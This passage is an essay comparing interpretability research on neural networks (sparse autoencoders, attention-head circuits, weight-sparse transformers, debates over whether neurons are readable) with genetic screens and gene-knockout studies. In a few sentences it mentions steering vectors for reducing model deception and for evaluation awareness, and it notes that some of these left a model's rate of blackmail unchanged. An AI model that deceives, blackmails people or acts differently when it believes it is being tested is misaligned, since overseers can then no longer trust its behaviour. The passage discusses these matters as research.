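The first term is the reconstruction error, and the rest is a sparsity penalty that grows as the autoencoder uses more features or activates them more strongly. λ sets the balance between the two. If λ is zero, the autoencoder can copy *x* using an unreadable mixture of many features, and if it is very large, only a few features are active but the reconstruction loses much of the information in *x*.

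Sparse autoencoders revealed features that were not visible in individual neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes curve detectors that filled gaps in the family Olah's team had catalogued. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts.

But a reconstruction only approximates the model. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that putting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit would require autoencoders at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse. Gao basically agreed, and proposed also judging autoencoders by whether people could explain when each feature is active, an idea that his feature-quality measure develops.

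### The circuit that picks a name

Other researchers used attention heads as their units. These are components that move information from one position in the text to another, and GPT-2 small has 144 of them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) looked for the heads that supply "Mary" at the end of the sentence about John giving someone a drink. GPT-2 small preferred the correct name in 99.3% of such sentences.

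They worked backward from the output. For each head, they replaced what it sent along a particular route with what it would have sent for a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell, the route mattered. They then looked for the heads that influenced the ones they had already found.

The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Three classes carry out the main steps. The first detects that "John" has appeared twice, the second turns attention away from "John", and the third copies the remaining name to the output. The other classes include heads that make the correct answer less likely and backup heads that take over when researchers ablate the main ones.

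Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit performed as well as the whole model, whether it was complete and whether every head in it was needed. The circuit did much better than a simpler candidate but failed the hardest tests. They also did not explain the feed-forward layers, where the neurons are. When they ablated all but the first of these layers, the model could no longer do the task. So even for a simple task in a small model, the explanation was complicated and left out something essential.

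### Training models to have simpler circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this complexity by changing how they trained the model. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and it was harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

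They trained the models on Python code and chose 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, an automatic procedure searched for the circuit, the smallest set of parts that could still do the task well with every other part fixed at its average activation over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Ablating only the circuit badly damaged performance, so its parts were also necessary.

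In one task, the model must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind. Another's output is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark comes next. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

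Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model fail. The model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This prediction is better evidence of understanding than the circuit's small size, because the researchers learned something new about the model's behaviour from it.

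In his later post, Gao calls these circuits orders of magnitude simpler than the one Wang and colleagues found. The older circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,600 channels in all. The new circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also passed a slightly stricter test. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with averages over similar sentences, which preserved information about sentence structure, while the new test used averages over all the training data.

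The comparison somewhat favours the newer work, because Gao's team trained models to be readable while Wang's team had to explain an existing one. Gao acknowledges this but thinks researchers can probably extend the method to existing models. His team has preliminary results from training a sparse model to match an existing ordinary one, using "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations.

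Gao and colleagues also chose the tasks first, then looked for the parts, so their work is mostly evidence that full explanations are possible. They hope to read circuits directly from the connections in future. The four main components of the quotation circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 the circuit uses, so tracing connections without a task in mind might be practical. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), starts from single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones have an understandable role, far more than in ordinary models.

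Sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The team also had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao hopes that researchers could use a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, to learn how to build the next one. Anthropic's circuit tracing, by contrast, gives up some rigour so that researchers can study the largest models.

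### Whether neurons were readable all along

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, worked with Olah on InceptionV1 and started the OpenAI project that found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he now argues that the field misread its early evidence and that researchers can study neurons directly, without first training a second network to untangle them.

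He has reinterpreted the cat-and-car neuron as responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. This explanation should have to pass the test that the sleekness explanation failed. If it is right, the neuron should also respond to a suitable V shape on something that is neither a cat nor a car.

The best-known example of superposition was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that nothing reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

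His experiments with InceptionV1 are more persuasive. When his team first studied the network, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, using improvements that other developers had introduced to help deep layers learn, and found 99–100% of those neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, which separated into specific cars in the larger ones. Superposition suggests that the smaller versions should have mixed more unrelated concepts instead.

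Superposition could have passed this test, so the result is stronger evidence than a new reading of an old example. It still depends on judgements about what is easy to interpret, and it concerns networks that classify images. Sparse autoencoders also found curve detectors in the original InceptionV1, which suggests that a list of neurons can leave out some features.

Cammarata has also studied language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues examined neuron poles, the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation. They estimated that about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that another 7% had two related jobs. They did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

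He argues that many of a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which the neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think its inputs had nothing in common.

### Testing descriptions of neurons

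Cammarata and his colleagues published more systematic results the following month. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its feed-forward layers contain many separate blocks, called experts, and only a few process each token (a word or piece of a word).

The first experiment tested how many activations the model needs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero for each token raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. If most of a neuron's weak activations hardly matter, researchers can concentrate on explaining the strong ones.

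Next, they traced which parts of the network drove each neuron and which parts used its output, and grouped the results into distinct roles. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some were genuinely polysemantic, but had only a few roles each.

AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues scored in several ways:

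- A model that had only the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, when the alternative was random text.
- The team ablated a neuron and then put back activations that a model had predicted from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that it was possible to repair.
- Using the descriptions, a model could write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

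The 95% is the least impressive of these results, because even a vague idea of a neuron's subject would often be enough to tell relevant text from random text. Writing text that activates a neuron more strongly than any known example is harder, and shows that the description works on new inputs. The 73% comes closest to Gao's measure of feature quality, but Gao wants the whole model to keep working when predictions replace real activations. Errors that are tolerable in one neuron could add up across thousands.

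### How much the percentages show

The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so they do not show that researchers went from understanding 1.7% of neurons to understanding 90% in three years. The 2023 project counted neurons whose explanation predicted more than half of the variation in their activation. The audit counted poles that seemed to have one main job, and a person can recognise a neuron's job without being able to predict its activation well. The models and the tools for explaining them had also changed.

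Cammarata himself says the 90% also depends on thresholds. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic*, but weakly to stories of other voyages and technologies such as steam engines. Counting the weak activations makes the neuron seem less focused. When he considered only strong activations, in small samples, about 97% of neurons made sense. Researchers must also decide whether the same idiom in two languages is one thing or two. He regards all such figures as rough, and kept one in the essay because early readers felt lost without it.

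Many researchers were unconvinced. *Media Monitor* lists objections from three of them, all made before the companion paper appeared. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he also thought it used the word "readable" too loosely.

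Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far. He said the work was not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question. The companion paper partly answers Potts, since it tests descriptions on a modern language model. It does less to answer Hilton, because knowing what each neuron responds to falls far short of explaining how millions of them together produce an answer.

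The pruning result also looks less clear-cut across more models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The paper also notes that Tigges and colleagues did not prune one expert, which processes every token. Counting that expert's neurons raises the share kept from 7.8% to about 18%, although ranking all the neurons together lowers it to 12%.

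The choice of text could also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) wants the same methods applied to gibberish, patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to defeat its safety training. This is reasonable, because developers want interpretability to warn them about unfamiliar situations.

Other work supports the return to neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to seemingly unrelated questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds "John". They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

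Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, but not in the neurons. She argues that overlapping concepts everywhere would create too much interference, and that compression is needed more in the residual stream than in the neurons. If she is right, researchers could catalogue neurons directly but would still need other methods to separate the concepts in the residual stream, where many probes and steering vectors operate.

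The dispute matters to the comparison with genetics because reverse genetics depends on an agreed list of genes. Two teams that train sparse autoencoders on the same model can get different lists of features. The model's architecture fixes its neurons, so everyone who studies the model works with the same neurons and can build on earlier descriptions of them.

### Whether anyone could hold the full explanation

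Even a perfect catalogue might be too large to use. A commenter on Gao's post objected, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott did, that a model contains far more detail than anyone can hold in mind.

The commenter said that looking up only the relevant detail for each question does not fully solve the problem. To be certain of an answer, people would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which again requires all the detail. They could settle for answers that are just more reliable than those from pragmatic methods. But the commenter had become less optimistic about this too, partly because networks can compensate for ablated parts, and wondered why anyone would still call such work ambitious.

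This objection is strong against claims of certainty but weaker against Gao's practical arguments, since a debugger is useful even to programmers who could never prove their whole program correct. Gao says full understanding might not be possible, and defends pursuing it as a big bet with a big payoff. The commenter liked most of the research Gao described and thought much of it was more likely than other work to apply to very different future systems.

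AI agents could also do much of the reading, as they did for Tigges and colleagues. A large catalogue would then be easier to produce and search, but people would have to rely on the agents to notice what matters in it.

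## How fast screens for mutants found genes

Supporters of the two strategies disagree about which yields more discoveries for the same effort. Nanda and colleagues think researchers waste less time when they start from a behaviour that matters, while Gao expects an account of the parts to reveal things nobody thought to look for. Geneticists worked from traits on a large scale between the mid-1960s and the early 1980s, when Leland Hartwell screened yeast for mutants, Sydney Brenner screened worms, and Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus screened fly embryos. Together they identified about 250 genes.

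| Screen | What the researchers looked for | Mutants | Genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast (Hartwell's group, 1973) | Cells that grow but cannot finish dividing | 148 | 32 |
| Worms (Brenner, 1974) | Abnormal movement or shape | about 300 | 96 |
| Fly embryos (Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus, 1980–1984) | Defects in the outer covering of the larva | almost 600 | about 120 |

### Yeast cells that could not divide

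Hartwell wanted to know how a cell controls division. A mutation that always stops division also stops the strain from growing, so it can't be kept for study. He therefore used conditional mutants, which are healthy in one set of conditions and defective in another. His were temperature-sensitive, so he could keep a strain alive at a cooler temperature and warm a sample to see what went wrong.

By 1967 he had a large collection of these mutants. But Reid, Culotti and colleagues (2015) recall in *Forty-five years of cell-cycle genetics* that the mutants died in the heat for many different reasons, and he had no way to recognise the ones with a fault in division. He worked on the synthesis of RNA and protein instead.

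The solution came out of an unrelated project. On the evening of 30 November 1968, Hartwell and Brian Reid, then an undergraduate, were examining time-lapse experiments to see whether mutants with misshapen buds passed the shape on to their offspring. A yeast cell divides by growing a bud, which gets larger until it separates. Hartwell and Reid realised that the size of the bud shows how far the cell has got through division. If a mutant lacks something needed for one step of division, its cells will keep growing but will all stop dividing at the same stage.

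Reid spent most of the next summer at a microscope in a room heated to 37°C, and by September he and Hartwell had about 150 likely mutants. *Genetic Control of the Cell-Division Cycle in Yeast, I. Detection of Mutants* (Hartwell, Culotti and Reid, 1970) described the first three genes. For each mutant, the photographs showed when in the cycle a cell normally needs the gene and where cells get stuck without it.

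The main search took one summer. It could have started a year or more earlier if anyone had known what to look at.

### Telling whether two mutants share a gene

Two mutants with the same defect may have damage in the same gene or in different ones. Geneticists find out with a complementation test, which works because most mutations are recessive, meaning that an organism with one damaged and one working copy of the gene is normal. The researcher crosses the two mutants so that the offspring inherit one mutation from each. If both mutations are in the same gene, the offspring have no working copy of it and show the defect. If the mutations are in different genes, the offspring have a working copy of each and look normal.

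Testing every pair among 148 mutants would take 10,878 crosses, so researchers find ways to test fewer pairs. Brenner worked out which chromosome a worm mutation was on and tested it only against others on that chromosome. Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus first sorted their embryos by appearance, which worked less well when different mutations in one gene caused defects of different severity.

Without these tests, nobody knows how many genes a screen has found. A later screen of zebrafish produced 4,264 mutants. In the interview *Zebrafish Functional Genomics* (2000), Stefan Schulte-Merker, who was planning a second screen, said it was hard to tell how many genes they represented. Dividing by an average of 2.4 mutants per gene gives an estimate of about 1,777 genes, which is accurate only if that average holds for the whole collection.

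Behaviour-first researchers have no test as clean as this. Suppose two steering vectors, made from different prompts, both reduce deception. A researcher can measure the angle between them, but they may only partly overlap, and even unrelated directions could act on the same later step in the computation. Counting the steering vectors that work is therefore more like counting mutants than counting genes.

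### Worms that moved badly

Brenner was interested in how genes specify a nervous system, and he chose a worm about a millimetre long because its nerve cells were few enough to map completely. He did his first mutagenesis in 1967 and published the results in 1974, according to Jorgensen and Mango's *The Art and Design of Genetic Screens*.

The worm suited this work because most individuals are hermaphrodites that fertilise themselves. If a worm carries one damaged copy of a gene, a quarter of its offspring inherit two damaged copies and show the defect without any deliberate cross. Worms that can barely move can also survive and reproduce, since they live on a plate covered with food and do not have to find a mate. Brenner's *The Genetics of Caenorhabditis elegans* describes mutants that are paralysed, that twitch, or that roll as they crawl and so travel in circles. It maps 96 genes, most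 of which affect movement.

### Fly embryos with missing segments

Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus wanted to find most or all of the genes that shape a fly embryo. Some of their colleagues thought this was hopeless because embryos contain tens of thousands of different RNA molecules, and a broad screen might produce more mutants than anyone could analyse.

Wieschaus and Nüsslein-Volhard chose to examine the cuticle, the outer covering of the larva. It carries belts of tiny hooks in a regular pattern, so an observer can quickly see that a segment is missing or faces the wrong way. It also stays intact for some time after the embryo dies, which gave them longer to collect dead embryos. *The Heidelberg Screen for Pattern Mutants of Drosophila* (Wieschaus and Nüsslein-Volhard, 2016) describes how they fed male flies a mutagen and inbred the descendants until a quarter of the eggs in an affected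 line had two copies of the mutation. Two people examined each embryo together, partly because they did not know what to expect and were afraid of missing something.

With two main co-workers, they set up 26,978 lines in about a year. *From Molecular Patterns to Morphogenesis* (Wieschaus, 1995) gives the yield at each stage. The lines contained about 18,000 mutations that killed the fly at some point in its life. About 4,300 of these killed it as an embryo, and 580 visibly changed the embryo's outer form. Complementation tests assigned the 580 to 139 genes. The team dropped 20 of these genes, each with only one mutation and a nondescript defect, which left about 120, or one for every 225 lines.

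The defects also suggested how the genes worked together. Some mutants lacked a block of neighbouring segments, others lacked parts of the pattern at every second segment, and others had a fault in every segment. Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus used only the appearance of dead larvae to propose that the embryo divides itself in steps, from large regions down to single segments. Other researchers later found that one gene from the first group was active in a single broad region, genes from the second in seven stripes, and a gene from the third in fourteen. These findings strongly supported the proposal.

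### When to stop looking

A screen reaches saturation when it has hit every gene it is able to detect. Researchers can estimate how close they are from *m*, the average number of hits per gene. If each treated sperm has a small chance *p* of carrying a mutation in a particular gene, the chance that all *N* sperm miss that gene is

(1 − *p*)ᴺ ≈ e⁻ᴺᵖ = e⁻ᵐ

Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus used a dose of mutagen that hit any given gene in about one of every 1,000 sperm. With 1,000 lines, the average number of hits per gene, *m*, would have been 1, and they would have missed 37% of the genes. They aimed for about five times as many lines, which would reduce the share missed to e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. Doubling the number of lines from there would have found less than another 1% of the genes.

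The same formula can be used to estimate *m*. *A Systematic Screen for Tube Morphogenesis and Branching Genes* describes a study of the fly's airways in which researchers bred about 4,300 lines, each with one mutagen-treated copy of the third chromosome. In 73% of the lines, that chromosome carried at least one lethal mutation, so 27% had none. Since e⁻¹·³ is about 0.27, the average was 1.3 lethal mutations per chromosome, or 5,600 in all. That is about four hits on average for each of roughly 1,370 essential genes, and the researchers expected to have hit 97% of them at least once.

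Repeats provide a check that does not depend on the formula. Toward the end of each Heidelberg screen, new mutants were almost always in genes the team had already found. A second screen of the X chromosome, as large as the first, added only one gene.

Behaviour-first researchers could run a similar check by searching for causes of a behaviour many times, with fresh prompts and different methods, and recording how often they found the same ones again. If nearly every result were a repeat, they would have some reason to stop. They can't tell from a single vector that works how many other causes they have missed.

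### Why real screens miss more

The formula assumes that every gene is equally easy to hit and to notice. If half the genes average nine hits and the other half average one, the overall average is still five, but the screen misses about 18% of the genes instead of 0.7%.

Brenner found some genes much more often than others. His main collection included 258 mutants in 77 genes, not counting those on the X chromosome. He hit 27 of these genes only once and six of them more than eight times. If all the genes had been equally easy to find, he should have hit about ten of them once, and probably none more than eight times. Under the same assumption, the Poisson formula implies that he missed about three genes. A method ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species from the numbers seen once and twice suggests that he missed at least 17.

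Some genes were easy to miss because their mutants were hard to notice. Mutants in the gene *unc-44* are small, paralysed and slow to grow, and are easily lost on a crowded plate. Brenner found two, where he might have expected about thirty. When he searched a smaller set of worms more carefully, with the offspring of each carrier on a separate plate, he found three more *unc-44* mutants, along with mutants in five genes that were not represented in the main collection.

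Other genes have a backup that can do the same job, so disabling either one may have little visible effect. Two of the fly segmentation genes, *gooseberry* and *sloppy-paired*, have near-duplicates beside them on the chromosome, and embryos that lack both members of a pair have much stronger defects than embryos that lack only one. The backup heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit could hide a component from an ablation study in the same way.

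A fly embryo can also live for a while on what its mother put into the egg, which can hide the effect of a mutation in its own genes. *The iBeetle large-scale RNAi screen reveals gene functions for insect development* gives some idea of how many genes this affects. Researchers suppressed genes in flour beetles in a way that reduced both the mother's supply and the embryo's own. Of the genes whose suppression was lethal, 58% caused death at the embryo stage, compared with 20% in the fly screens. The species differ, but the researchers think the mother's supply is a likely reason for the gap.

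Flies use many genes several times during development, so an embryo that dies the first time it needs a gene doesn't show what the gene does later. In the airway screen, 40% of lines produced no larvae old enough to examine, presumably because the mutants died early. The researchers turned to mosaic animals, in which only some cells carry the mutation and the rest keep the animal alive.

The choice of trait can exclude a whole class of genes. Wieschaus had hoped to learn how cells change shape as well as how they acquire their identities. But when other researchers used drugs to block all new RNA production, embryos became abnormal an hour earlier than any of the Heidelberg mutants, so some genes that acted during that hour must have been missing from the collection.

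To find them, his group deleted large stretches of chromosome and watched the living embryos. They found seven regions that together accounted for the early defects. By 1995 researchers had identified the genes in three of the regions, and all three make proteins associated with the cell's internal skeleton. Most of the Heidelberg genes identified by then make proteins that switch other genes on and off or carry signals between cells. The original screen was close to saturation only for genes whose mutations visibly alter the cuticle.

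The cuticle was still a good choice of trait to screen. In the early 1990s Corey Goodman's laboratory screened another 13,000 lines for faults in the nervous system and found several important new genes, though far fewer than the Heidelberg team had. Many of the genes that organise the nervous system were already in the Heidelberg collection.

### From a trait to a stretch of DNA

After complementation tests and mapping, a geneticist knows that a gene exists and roughly where it is, but not its DNA sequence. Before researchers had whole genome sequences, finding that sequence often took much longer than the screen.

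Hartwell's group had 32 genes by 1973 but no general way to find out what they were. Reid and colleagues date the solution to 1980, when Kim Nasmyth and Steven Reed showed how to put pieces of normal yeast DNA into a mutant and see which piece let it grow in the heat. Identifying Brenner's genes was also slow. *Modeling neurodegeneration in Caenorhabditis elegans* describes mapping them as arduous, with no guarantee that anyone could then isolate the DNA.

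The Heidelberg team set up and examined its mutant lines in about a year, but identifying the genes took much longer. Researchers published the first isolated genes in 1984–85. They had identified 75 of the 120 by 1995 and 95 by 2002, and Wieschaus and Nüsslein-Volhard report that five still had no definite match in the genome in 2016. Many laboratories shared this work because the team gave its mutants away before publishing them.

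Progress was slower still in people, whom geneticists cannot mutate or cross. They had to rely on families with an inherited disease and a method called positional cloning. They looked for a marker that affected relatives inherited along with the disease. Then they collected overlapping pieces of DNA from the region around the marker, looked for genes in them, and compared those genes in patients and healthy people.

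In 1983 James Gusella and colleagues linked Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, to a marker on chromosome 4. A large collaboration did not identify the gene until 1993. In patients, it has too many repeats of the three DNA letters CAG. Researchers linked cystic fibrosis, which clogs the lungs with thick mucus, to chromosome 7 in 1985 and found the gene more quickly, in 1989. Its most common mutation removes three letters of DNA. In both cases, researchers knew which trait they wanted to explain and spent years looking for its cause.

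### What takes the time in a language model

In a language model, localisation can be one of the quickest steps. Once researchers have suitable prompts, such as the single pair that produced Anthropic's best vector for evaluation awareness, finding a direction takes hours at most. They still have to show that the direction causes the behaviour, and tracing a full circuit can take months. But if they need only a direction, they avoid the longest delay geneticists faced, which makes starting from behaviour more attractive than it was in genetics.

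Interpretability researchers still face the problem that delayed Hartwell, which is finding a trait that singles out the mechanism of interest and is easy to score many times. Nobody has found a trait that is as useful for studying deception as the yeast bud was for studying the cell cycle. A screen that scored only how often a model mentions being tested would have counted many of Anthropic's vectors as successes, though those vectors left the rate of blackmail unchanged.

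The Heidelberg screen is also weaker support for Google DeepMind's approach than its yield suggests. Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus say that curiosity alone drove the work at first. They kept any mutant with a specific fault in the pattern instead of picking one defect in advance. Researchers looking for disease genes did start from a single trait because it mattered, and the Huntington's group spent ten years on one gene. Much of the difference in speed comes from working with people instead of flies, but some of it comes from the breadth of the search. Once the fly lines existed, noticing more kinds of defect took little extra effort.

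The nearest equivalent in a language model would be to ablate many parts, one at a time, and record every specific change in the model's answers. Researchers would decide afterwards which changes to pursue. They would need ablations mild enough to leave the model fluent. If the model produced gibberish, they could learn little about what else the missing part does, just as geneticists can learn little about a gene's other roles from an embryo that dies too early.

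## What deleting every gene revealed

Geneticists have run a similar experiment on yeast, worms and mice, disabling thousands of genes one at a time and recording what changed. They found many genes that decades of screens had missed, but at first most of these genes seemed to do nothing.

### Genes nobody had been looking for

The surprises began before anyone had deleted genes systematically. In 1992 a European project finished sequencing yeast chromosome III, the first chromosome to be sequenced in full. *The complete DNA sequence of yeast chromosome III* (1992) reports 182 stretches of DNA that looked like genes. Geneticists already knew 37 of them, and another 29 resembled sequences in databases. The remaining 116 were unfamiliar.

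Wood, Lock and colleagues recall in *Hidden in plain sight* (2019) that researchers had expected to find few new proteins in an organism as well studied as yeast. André Goffeau, who coordinated the project, said there was a whole class of genes "of which we were totally ignorant", according to Down To Earth's *Yeast genes spring surprise on scientists* (1992).

The rest of the genome followed four years later. *Life with 6000 Genes* (Goffeau, Barrell and colleagues, 1996) reported 5,885 likely protein-coding genes. Before the project, genetic analysis had identified perhaps 1,000 genes of all kinds. One of the new genes makes gamma tubulin, a protein that helps organise the cell's internal skeleton. Several groups had searched hard for that gene without finding it.

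Sequencing found far more genes than screens had, but a sequence doesn't show what a gene is for. Computers could classify about half of the yeast proteins by resemblance to known ones, but the labels were often vague. "Protein kinase", for example, means that a protein attaches phosphate groups to other proteins. As Wood and colleagues point out, the label is not very informative until someone finds, say, that cells without the kinase can't divide their nuclei properly when making reproductive cells.

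The chromosome III team disrupted 55 of the new genes to learn more about them. Three were essential. The team tested 42 of the others for further effects and found none for 28.

### How to disable a chosen gene

To knock out a yeast gene, a researcher makes a piece of DNA that carries a marker, such as a gene for drug resistance. Its ends match the DNA on either side of the target gene. The cell's own machinery for exchanging DNA lines up the matching ends and replaces the gene with the marker. The researcher then adds the drug, which kills the cells that did not make the swap. Mouse geneticists alter embryonic stem cells in a similar way, or use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place.

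RNA interference silences a gene without changing its DNA. A cell makes a protein by first copying the gene into messenger RNA. Plants and animals have a defence, probably against viruses, in which short pieces of double-stranded RNA disable any messenger RNA with a matching sequence, as *Supersensitive Worms Reveal New Gene Functions* (2003) explains. Researchers can trigger this defence by supplying double-stranded RNA that matches a gene, though some of the gene's output may remain. Like most ablations in a language model, RNA interference blocks a part's effect without changing the underlying instructions.

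### Testing every yeast gene

In 2002 Giaever, Chu and colleagues described the yeast deletion collection in *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome*. They had deleted 5,916 genes, or 96.5% of those they attempted. Yeast could not grow without 1,105 of these genes (18.7%), even on a rich glucose medium. Earlier researchers had recognised only 57% of those 1,105 genes as essential.

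About 15% of the surviving strains grew slowly on the same medium. The rest, which made up nearly 70% of the collection, grew normally.

To look for less obvious effects, Giaever and colleagues grew the surviving strains together under six conditions, including high salt and a diet of the sugar galactose. They used the DNA bar codes to see which strains became rarer over 15 generations. Each experiment ranked almost all the non-essential genes by how much the yeast needed them in that condition. The researchers already knew which gene each strain lacked, so they avoided the years of mapping that followed the yeast and fly screens.

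Geneticists had studied for decades how yeast uses galactose, but the experiment found ten more genes that yeast needs to grow well on it. The team separately grew some of the strains lacking one of these genes, and those strains reached 44–91% of the normal growth rate. Someone looking at colonies on a plate could easily miss the milder defects. High salt slowed the growth of 62 strains, and researchers had not linked the genes missing from 47 of them to salt, despite two earlier searches of the whole genome.

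The collection also left out strains that lack the main pumps for removing sodium from the cell, because the genes for those pumps are too similar to delete automatically. The salt experiment therefore could not detect some of the genes most likely to matter.

A few deletions were also misleading. One strain grew poorly in salt because its deletion also removed part of a neighbouring gene that yeast needs to tolerate salt. Interpretability researchers can be misled in the same way if a model stores concepts in overlapping directions, because removing one direction also removes part of the others.

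### Worms and mice

Simmer, Moorman and colleagues (2003), in *Genome-Wide RNAi of C. elegans Using the Hypersensitive rrf-3 Strain*, describe a library of bacteria that covers nearly 90% of the worm's 19,427 predicted genes. Each strain makes double-stranded RNA for one gene, and researchers can silence that gene by feeding the strain to worms. When Ravi Kamath and colleagues tried the library on ordinary laboratory worms, they saw effects for only about 10% of the genes.

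Simmer and colleagues repeated the survey with mutant worms that are unusually sensitive to RNA interference. They found effects for another 393 genes, an increase of 23%, which brought the total to roughly 12% of the genes in the library. Some genes had looked unimportant only because the first survey had not silenced them strongly enough. But even in the sensitive worms, silencing the great majority of genes had no visible effect.

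Mouse geneticists have tested fewer genes but examined each mutant more thoroughly. The International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium aims to knock out every protein-coding gene. It began in 2011 and involves 21 institutes in 15 countries. For each mutant line, it breeds at least seven females and seven males and compares them with normal mice of the same age and sex, according to *Systematic Ocular Phenotyping of Knockout Mouse Lines*. The standard tests cover 16 categories, including anatomy, blood chemistry and ageing.

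By 2025 the consortium had data on 9,277 genes and had recorded 113,803 significant effects (Wilson, Bülbül Ataç and colleagues, 2025, *International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium Portal*). That is an average of about 12 per gene, though some knockout mice still show no effect.

Genes that cause inherited diseases in people are a good check on these tests, because researchers already know that they matter. Wilson and colleagues list 2,938 such genes with a corresponding mouse knockout. The mouse shared at least one feature of the human disease in 1,435 cases, and they found no match in the other 1,503. Differences between mice and people explain some of these failures, but in other cases the consortium had no test for the relevant symptom.

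### Why so many deletions seemed harmless

Backup genes, which flies have for some of their segmentation genes, may explain some of the harmless deletions in yeast, but not most. Giaever and colleagues found a similar gene elsewhere in the genome for only 8.5% of the non-essential genes, compared with 1% of the essential ones. Two quite different pathways can also compensate for each other, and researchers can show this by blocking one with a chemical and deleting a gene from the other. *Chemical-genetic profile analysis of five inhibitory compounds in yeast* calls this combination a "double hit". Cells may also adjust the activity of other genes to make up for the lost one.

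The gene may also matter only in situations that nobody has tested, as Goffeau and colleagues suspected in 1996. Wild yeast lives on rotting figs and grapes, where it faces problems it never meets in a laboratory, and biologists knew too little about its natural life to recreate them. Some duplicates also turned out to have different functions. Yeast has several genes for the enzyme citrate synthase, but two of them make versions that work in different compartments of the cell.

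Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues tested this explanation in 2008 by running 1,144 assays that exposed the yeast deletion strains to many chemicals and environmental stresses. Wood and colleagues report that only 34% of the deletions affected growth under standard laboratory conditions, but 97% did in at least one of the conditions tested.

However, a strain could easily show an effect in at least one of more than a thousand tests by chance. If each test gave a false alarm for one strain in 1,000, a strain with no real defect would still have a 68% chance of failing at least one of 1,144 tests. Whether the 97% is convincing therefore depends on how strong and repeatable the effects are.

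In *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome*, Turco, Chang and colleagues (2023) assembled a much larger dataset, combining 14,495 screens of the deletion strains from 531 publications. They counted an effect as strong if a strain was more than three standard deviations from the most typical one. Virtually every gene had a strong effect in at least one screen, but the median gene had one in only 0.6% of screens. If the measurements followed a bell curve, chance alone would produce strong effects in about 0.3% of screens. The least active tenth of genes fell below that rate, so the number of strong effects alone is poor evidence that these genes do anything.

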